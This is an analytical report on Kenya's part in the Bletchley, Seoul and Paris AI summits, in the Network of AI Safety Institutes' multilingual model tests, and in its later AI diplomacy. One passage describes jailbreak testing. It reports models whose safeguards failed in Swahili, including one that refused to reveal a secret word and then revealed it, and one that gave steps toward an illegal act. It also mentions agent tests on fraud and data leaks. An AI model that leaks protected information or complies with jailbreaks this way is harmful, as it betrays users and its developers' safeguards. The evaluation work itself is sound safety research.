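The Charter is more opinionated than the Statement. Its endorsers argue that technology tends to benefit people who are already well off and harm the most disadvantaged. They agree on principles of openness, accountability, participation and transparency, and recognise that nobody should develop or deploy AI where it is incompatible with international human rights law.

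The Charter's most distinctive argument is that the main obstacle to public interest AI is a shortage of high-quality, properly governed data, rather than computing power, as many people assume. The Charter also favours smaller models, which need less data and computing power and can serve particular communities. This argument is attractive for Kenya because most of its languages have little digital text or speech for training and testing AI, and Kenyan institutions can collect such data far more cheaply than they could build a frontier model. But small models still need computers to run on, and the African Union's commissioner put high-performance computing near the top of her own list in Paris.

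The Charter also sets a deadline, which the Statement does not. The governments agreed to identify their contributions and settle on shared objectives in selected areas by 30 June 2025. No published Kenyan contribution from that process has been found, nor has a list from the other nine. The French foreign ministry later described the Charter as a commitment to support Current AI, although its text refers only to "a global initiative for AI in the public interest".

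### Kabogo and Thigo's account of the summit

The fullest Kenyan account of Paris is an opinion article that Kabogo and Thigo wrote for a Kenyan newspaper after the summit, Nation's *Kenya must take lead in shaping the future of AI* (2025). They say three principles guided Kenya's participation:

- **Local relevance:** AI should meet the needs of Kenyan communities, for example in health care and farming.
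- **Inclusivity:** all Kenyans should benefit, whatever their income or social position.
- **Sustainability:** developers and users should limit the environmental harm from AI and help to achieve the UN's development goals.

These principles fit the two texts that Kenya endorsed. Kabogo and Thigo describe the Charter fairly, but they do not say what Kenya asked for in the negotiations or which passages it changed. Their claim to have "played a significant role" in the outcomes is therefore based mainly on the preparatory work and on Kenya being a founding member of the platform.

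The article wrongly states that over 100 countries endorsed the Statement. According to the Statement's opening line, that is the number of countries participants came from. MLex's *Global 'sustainable, inclusive AI' declaration signed by China* (2025) reported on the day of the Statement that 58 of about 100 participating countries had signed. The error makes the agreement look much broader than it was, and the article leaves out that the United States and Britain did not sign.

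Kabogo and Thigo also write that Kenya was "leading efforts" within the Network to test AI models for bias and for accuracy in languages such as Swahili. Kenya was the only African member, but experts from other countries had led the Network's first joint test three months earlier.

Their most concrete news was about OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, talked with the delegation about support for local innovation. According to the article, OpenAI committed to working with Kenyan tech hubs and startups to improve access to its tools, develop talent and spread products suited to Africa. Kabogo and Thigo call this a partnership but give no budget, timetable or names of the hubs involved. No OpenAI announcement confirming the partnership has been found.

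Contact continued at a higher level in June 2026, when President Ruto announced that he had met Altman on the sidelines of the G7 summit in France (Ndege, 2026, *What Ruto's meeting with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman tells us*). They discussed making Nairobi the home of the first OpenAI Academy initiative in Eastern Africa, which would teach people to use AI. Sixteen months after Paris, this project was still under discussion. The academy would train people to use OpenAI's products, which is narrower than the support for local startups that Kabogo and Thigo had described.

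### Whether Paris pushed safety aside

Critics said the summit had sidelined AI risks, a complaint that appears in the subheading of Down To Earth's *AI Action Summit* (2025). The documents largely support them. The hosts had set out to look beyond risks, and the Statement left out nearly everything specific that governments had agreed in Seoul. It also does not mention the scientific report on AI safety, which governments had welcomed at Bletchley and which was published shortly before the Paris summit.

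The Paris summit still gave some attention to safety. Trust in AI was one of its five themes, and the French foreign ministry says Current AI would fund safety tools and the protection of children, among other things. These projects are useful but do not replace an agreement on what governments should do when a model is dangerous.

The usual reply is that most countries can barely use AI, let alone build it, and that this is the more basic problem. According to Dalberg, 37% of people in Africa are online, against 67% worldwide, and the continent has 1% of the world's data centre capacity. African AI startups raised $220 million in 2023, out of $91.9 billion invested in AI globally. A government in this position may reasonably care more about electricity, data and training than about thresholds for models that companies build in California.

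This is a good argument for putting access on the agenda but a weak one for removing safety, since the Seoul ministers had covered safety, innovation and inclusivity in one text. A country that imports its AI also depends on other people's testing, so Kenya has more reason than most to want firm promises from the countries where companies build frontier models.

Kenya probably lost little in practice, because the earlier promises had not brought it test results or a testing body of its own. The United States, where most leading developers are based, did not sign the Paris Statement anyway. But Kenya missed out on a new commitment that its officials could have cited when asking for help with testing.

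There is no sign that Kenya wanted a stronger passage on safety. In summarising the Statement's priorities in their article, Kabogo and Thigo describe the goal as AI that is "open, transparent and ethical", leaving out "safe, secure and trustworthy". They do not mention frontier AI, and they use the word "safety" only in the name of the Network.

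## How Kenya presents African priorities, and what has come of it

Kenyan officials seldom mention frontier AI in public. They argue instead that AI safety includes models working properly in African languages, and that poor countries need computing power, data and finance before they can manage AI's risks. They also present Kenya as a voice for Africa at meetings that few other Africans attend.

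### Swahili in the Network's tests

Thigo told Apolitical, a learning platform for public servants, that his team had joined the Network to explain "safety, security and inclusivity in our context". After Paris, he and Kabogo wrote that Kenya was "leading efforts" to test models in languages such as Swahili. The Network's reports give good reasons to test in Swahili but do not show Kenya leading the work.

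The Network had published three joint tests by October 2026. In the November 2024 pilot, American testers compared the performance of one of Meta's Llama models in 14 languages and found that it did much better in English than in Swahili or Yoruba. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found no record of an African role in that analysis.

The second test, in February 2025, dealt with safety. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how testers put about 700 prompts to two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in up to ten languages. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking (tricking a model into dropping its rules). A third model rated each answer as acceptable or not, and human annotators then checked the ratings.

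On average, the annotators accepted 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. Results in other languages were generally worse than in English, but stayed within about 10 to 15% of it. In Swahili, the gap between the two models reached 31 percentage points, so a Swahili speaker's safety depended heavily on which model they used. At least one model handled only about half of the Swahili jailbreaking prompts acceptably. Japanese and Korean had the same problem, so weak safeguards outside English don't affect only poor countries.

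Kenyan annotators judged the Swahili answers and wrote the chapter on them. They describe an answer that contained a refusal to reveal a secret word, followed by the word itself. Another answer gave some of the steps for an illegal act before stating that the act was illegal. One answer began "Samahani, siwezi" (Sorry, I can't), but the judging model did not classify it as a refusal. The models also mixed English into their answers, repeated the prompt or answered a different question.

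The Kenyan chapter gives examples of what goes wrong in Swahili but, unlike the Japanese and Korean chapters, doesn't report how often. Most of the test's results also come from a single run with few annotators, and neither model was among the most capable even at the time.

Another weakness was that the testers had translated existing prompts, some of which referred to Japanese celebrities. The third test, in July 2025, partly corrected this. It covered agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks using software tools. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that half of the exercise checked whether agents would commit fraud or leak sensitive information, and the other half dealt with cybersecurity. Kenya wrote 10 of the 79 fraud tasks, on subjects such as phishing and impersonation, and the simulated tools for them,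 so Kenyans were now helping to decide what to test as well as marking answers.

This test also produced the best evidence for Kenya's argument. Automated judges disagreed with human reviewers in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the judge, and Adan and colleagues note that disagreement was generally highest for Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. In the February test, the judge disagreed with people on at most 5% of Swahili answers, so the problem may be specific to agents. Developers like automated judges because they are cheap, but if the judges are unreliable in Swahili, someone has to pay Swahili speakers to check the results.

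Kenya did not lead either test. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), which the International Network of AI Safety Institutes released in Paris, names Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom as the leaders of the language test. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the agent test. Adan and colleagues compared the roles of all ten members and found no record of Kenya running a model in any exercise. Singapore ran the Kenyan fraud tasks on its own platform and supplied the scoring method.

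They caution that reports may describe the leaders' work more fully than other members' work, and that Canada, a rich country, has no recorded model runs either. Kenya may have agreed to this division of labour. Even so, four members outside the leadership contributed substantially to the design of the agent test, and Kenya was the only one of the four that did not also run models. Kabogo and Thigo could fairly have written that Kenya was responsible for the Swahili part of an exercise that others led.

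The reports also give partial evidence that Kenya has an AI safety institute. The Swahili chapter is credited to "Kenya AISI", and Adan and colleagues write that it has a permanent evaluation team and a multi-year mandate, but no publicly recorded computing power of its own. Kenya therefore has at least a working team under that name, though no founding document or budget for it has been found.

### Computing power, data and finance

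Thigo set out the economic argument most fully in the interview with Rutkowska. Only 24% of people in Eastern Africa and 42% in Kenya use the internet, he said, and more than 600 million Africans have no electricity. He wants the development system to fund technology "akin to rail, roads and waterways", and lenders to offer fairer credit so that countries can invest without going further into debt. He also doubted that a government with an economy of less than $100 billion could be an equal partner to a company worth $3 trillion.

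He said his team comes to safety talks "first, from the perspective of inclusivity and trust", and then turns to safety and security. When Rutkowska asked about the gaps in the global conversation, he named inclusivity.

In his CIO Africa article *AI Everything Summit Highlights Global AI Collaboration And Public Interest*, Thigo called the usual talk of "capacity building" in Africa a misdiagnosis. He wrote that the continent has the expertise but lacks data, computing power and affordable capital. This is in effect a criticism of the summit texts, which mostly offered Kenya capacity building. He is not entirely consistent, though, because he told Rutkowska that Africa lags in basic science and in the skills industry needs.

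Musalia Mudavadi, the Prime Cabinet Secretary and foreign minister, made a more political version of the argument at the Global AI Summit in Kigali in April 2025. He said Africans should not let fear "drive us out of town" on AI (Etyang, 2025, *Mudavadi*). He asked African governments to make it cheaper to invest in energy and to let private companies do more. He also said Kenya was investing heavily in data centres and had a grid that was about 93% green.

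Mudavadi clearly emphasized the opportunity AI offers. Neither Etyang nor Kihaki (2025), in *Kenya charts path to ethical, inclusive, and innovation-driven AI adoption says Mudavadi*, reports him naming a danger that Africans should take seriously. Seventeen months earlier, at Bletchley, Kenya had endorsed a warning about catastrophic harm. The two positions are compatible, since a government can take a risk seriously without giving up on the technology.

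He was promoting Kenya's first National AI Strategy, for 2025–2030, which the ICT ministry had just released. He said Kenya aims to lead in developing and selling AI models suited to African needs, and that its priority sectors are health care, agriculture, financial services and public administration. Data centres, cloud services and research hubs would support this, and officials were drafting laws. He also spoke of ethics, inclusivity and a secure AI ecosystem. The press accounts do not mention testing imported models or preparing for dangerous ones.

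At a webinar in February 2025, Grace Chege of the ILINA Program, which does research on AI safety in Africa, listed the resources that African researchers lack: specialised chips, cloud access, electricity, internet connections and money for safety work. She also described a problem that a Kenyan data centre would not solve, which is that frontier companies alone usually decide which parts of their models to release, and sometimes who gets access (Brookings, *Globalizing Perspectives on AI Safety*, transcript, 2025).

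Useful testing can also be fairly cheap. Adan and colleagues describe a speech recognition study by Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, that needed only about 20 hours on high-end chips. South African universities studied sentiment analysis in five languages with their own computers, some paid cloud services and no dedicated funding. Testing agents built on frontier models would cost more, but these cases suggest that a government can start testing the AI it imports long before it can afford infrastructure on the scale of a railway.

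Thigo therefore has a strong case for more finance but a weak one for leaving safety until later. His own remarks also raise doubts about the data centres. He told Rutkowska that Kenya has clean energy and good connections but "not sufficient workload for compute", and that it makes no economic sense for every country to build its own capacity. He proposes that countries share it instead. This is sensible, but neighbours would have to trust Kenya with their data and agree on rules for moving it across borders.

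### Speaking for Africa

Thigo says he wants to ensure that Africa "is not left behind", and in Kigali Mudavadi spoke of what "we" must do "as a continent". Kenyan officials do not usually claim a formal right to represent other countries, and no African Union decision giving them that right has been found.

Other African countries and the African Union can also speak for themselves. Nigeria and Rwanda have endorsed the same main summit texts as Kenya, and the African Union Commission endorsed the Paris Statement in its own right. Rwanda also hosted the meeting where Mudavadi spoke. Omelo's *Africa seeks control of AI safety as Eswatini launches standards centre* reports that Eswatini launched a centre for AI standards in October 2026, partly to make Africa less dependent on outside assessments. Mudavadi wants Kenya to become Africa's leading hub for developing AI models, which puts it in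 competition with the countries it might speak for.

Kenya's best argument for speaking on Africa's behalf is that it is the only African state in the Network. Kenya may be an imperfect representative, but without it Africa might have none, as in the pilot test, where nobody from Africa is recorded as having helped interpret the Swahili and Yoruba results. Kenya's Swahili work also benefits people in Tanzania and Uganda, where Swahili is also an official language.

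Kenya can also point to its record as a negotiator. According to *Kenya joins global elite shaping artificial intelligence rules* (Orwongo, 2026), it led the UN Environment Assembly to adopt its first resolution on AI and the environment in December 2025. Saudi Arabia, Russia and the United Arab Emirates forced the removal of references to AI's water and energy use before the resolution passed.

This reply is a good reason for Kenya to use its seat, but it does not make Kenya a representative of other African countries. To be one, Kenyan officials would have to ask those countries' governments what they want from the Network and report back to them, and there is no public record of them doing either. Tests in Swahili also cannot show how models behave in Hausa or Amharic. Tech Policy Press' *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* calls Kenya's membership an encouraging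 first step, but argues that Africa needs institutions that can produce their own evidence on safety. Kenya would have a better claim to speak for the region if it ran tests that its neighbours could use.

### Data workers

Kenya has more direct experience of data labeling than most governments at the summits, because workers in Nairobi label data for foreign AI companies. In January 2023, Time magazine reported that an outsourcing firm there had paid some of them less than $2 an hour to read and label descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for OpenAI.

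There is no known record of a Kenyan official raising these workers' conditions at Bletchley, Seoul or Paris. This is weak evidence that none did, because hardly any Kenyan remarks from the summits survive. But the Kenyan delegation had an obvious opportunity in Paris, where work was one of the summit's five themes and the delegation talked with OpenAI's chief executive.

A government that wants investment from AI companies has a reason not to embarrass them over pay. If Kenya did stay silent, it missed a chance to speak with more authority than almost anyone else present, on an issue it could have raised without computing power or finance.

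### Kenyan AI diplomacy since Paris

Since Paris, Kenya has taken on larger roles, mostly on access to AI and the protection of children. The organisers of the February 2026 New Delhi summit set up seven working groups beforehand. Kenya co-chaired the one on "democratizing" AI resources, according to *HC's Speech during AI Summit Pre-event* (High Commission of India, Nairobi, 2026). This is Kenya's most senior position on record in the summit series, and it matches Thigo's argument about sharing computing power. A different group, "Safe and Trusted AI", covered safety. No account of what Kenya proposed or achieved as co-chair has been found.

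Infrastructure was again prominent in May 2026, when African leaders met in Nairobi for the Africa Forward Summit. Ndege (2026), in *Why African presidents are now racing on AI infrastructure*, writes that African AI policy had been about ethics, digital literacy and support for startups a few years earlier, but governments were now discussing cloud services, control over data, regional computing capacity and models for local languages.

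President Ruto and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, also held a session in Nairobi on AI safety for children. In June, Kenya joined the G7 countries and others in calling for safer digital spaces for minors (Tongola, *G7, Kenya, and partners call for safer digital spaces for minors*). The leaders wanted young people to learn to recognise AI-generated content.

Thigo gave his own list of dangers in a radio interview in August 2026, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026):

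- **Human agency:** people who rely too much on AI may stop thinking for themselves, which he called "outsourcing our lives and our brains".
- **Child safety:** parents are "allowing technology to parent our kids", and families need to understand it better.
- **Exclusion:** AI may shut most people out of opportunities because it changes faster than they can adapt.

These are reasonable concerns in a country with high AI use, but none of them is a frontier risk as the Bletchley Declaration uses the term. Thigo's concern about loss of agency was about people choosing to hand over their thinking, which differs from the Bletchley governments' concern about losing control of systems that act against their developers' intentions. The account of the interview does not mention biological weapons, cyberattacks or models that evade oversight.

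In September, Kenya said it was preparing a declaration on AI safety with Australia, Britain and others. The declaration grew out of the same concern for children. Thigo said it gained momentum from Ruto's session with Macron, Capital FM reported. No text under Kenya's name has been found.

The declaration may have become part of a French initiative. On 10 November 2026, dozens of countries signed a French-led declaration on protecting children from AI, according to The National's *UAE joins French AI safety declaration to protect children* (2026). The two declarations share a subject and a French connection, but no source found so far links them or confirms that Kenya signed. Participants at the Paris Peace Forum heard that children must never be exposed to untested models. If governments adopted that rule, Kenya would have a new reason to ask developers for test results, because its children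 use the same models as children elsewhere.

Kenya has also begun to deal directly with a frontier developer. *Kenya Signs Responsible AI Declaration With Anthropic* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that Kenya and Anthropic signed a joint declaration on responsible AI, research and applications in September 2026, days after the company had named Kenya in a report on threats. The most valuable result for AI safety would be access to models for Kenyan evaluators, which membership of the Network does not appear to have given them.

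Kenya will host the next large event, the fourth REAIM summit on military AI, in Nairobi in April 2027. Thigo announced it in Geneva in June 2026 and said it would focus on "practical implementation", including training and stronger institutions, according to Capital FM's *Kenya to Host 2027 Global Summit on Military AI* (2026). Ndege expects Africa to be among the first places to feel the effects of military AI, from surveillance to autonomous drones (*The global debate over AI warfare is coming to Nairobi*, 2026).

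Of Kenya's engagements since Paris, this one comes closest to addressing the severe risks discussed at Bletchley. Delegates will probably debate how much control humans must keep over autonomous weapons. But their main subject will be how armed forces use AI, and general-purpose models could cause serious harm without military involvement.
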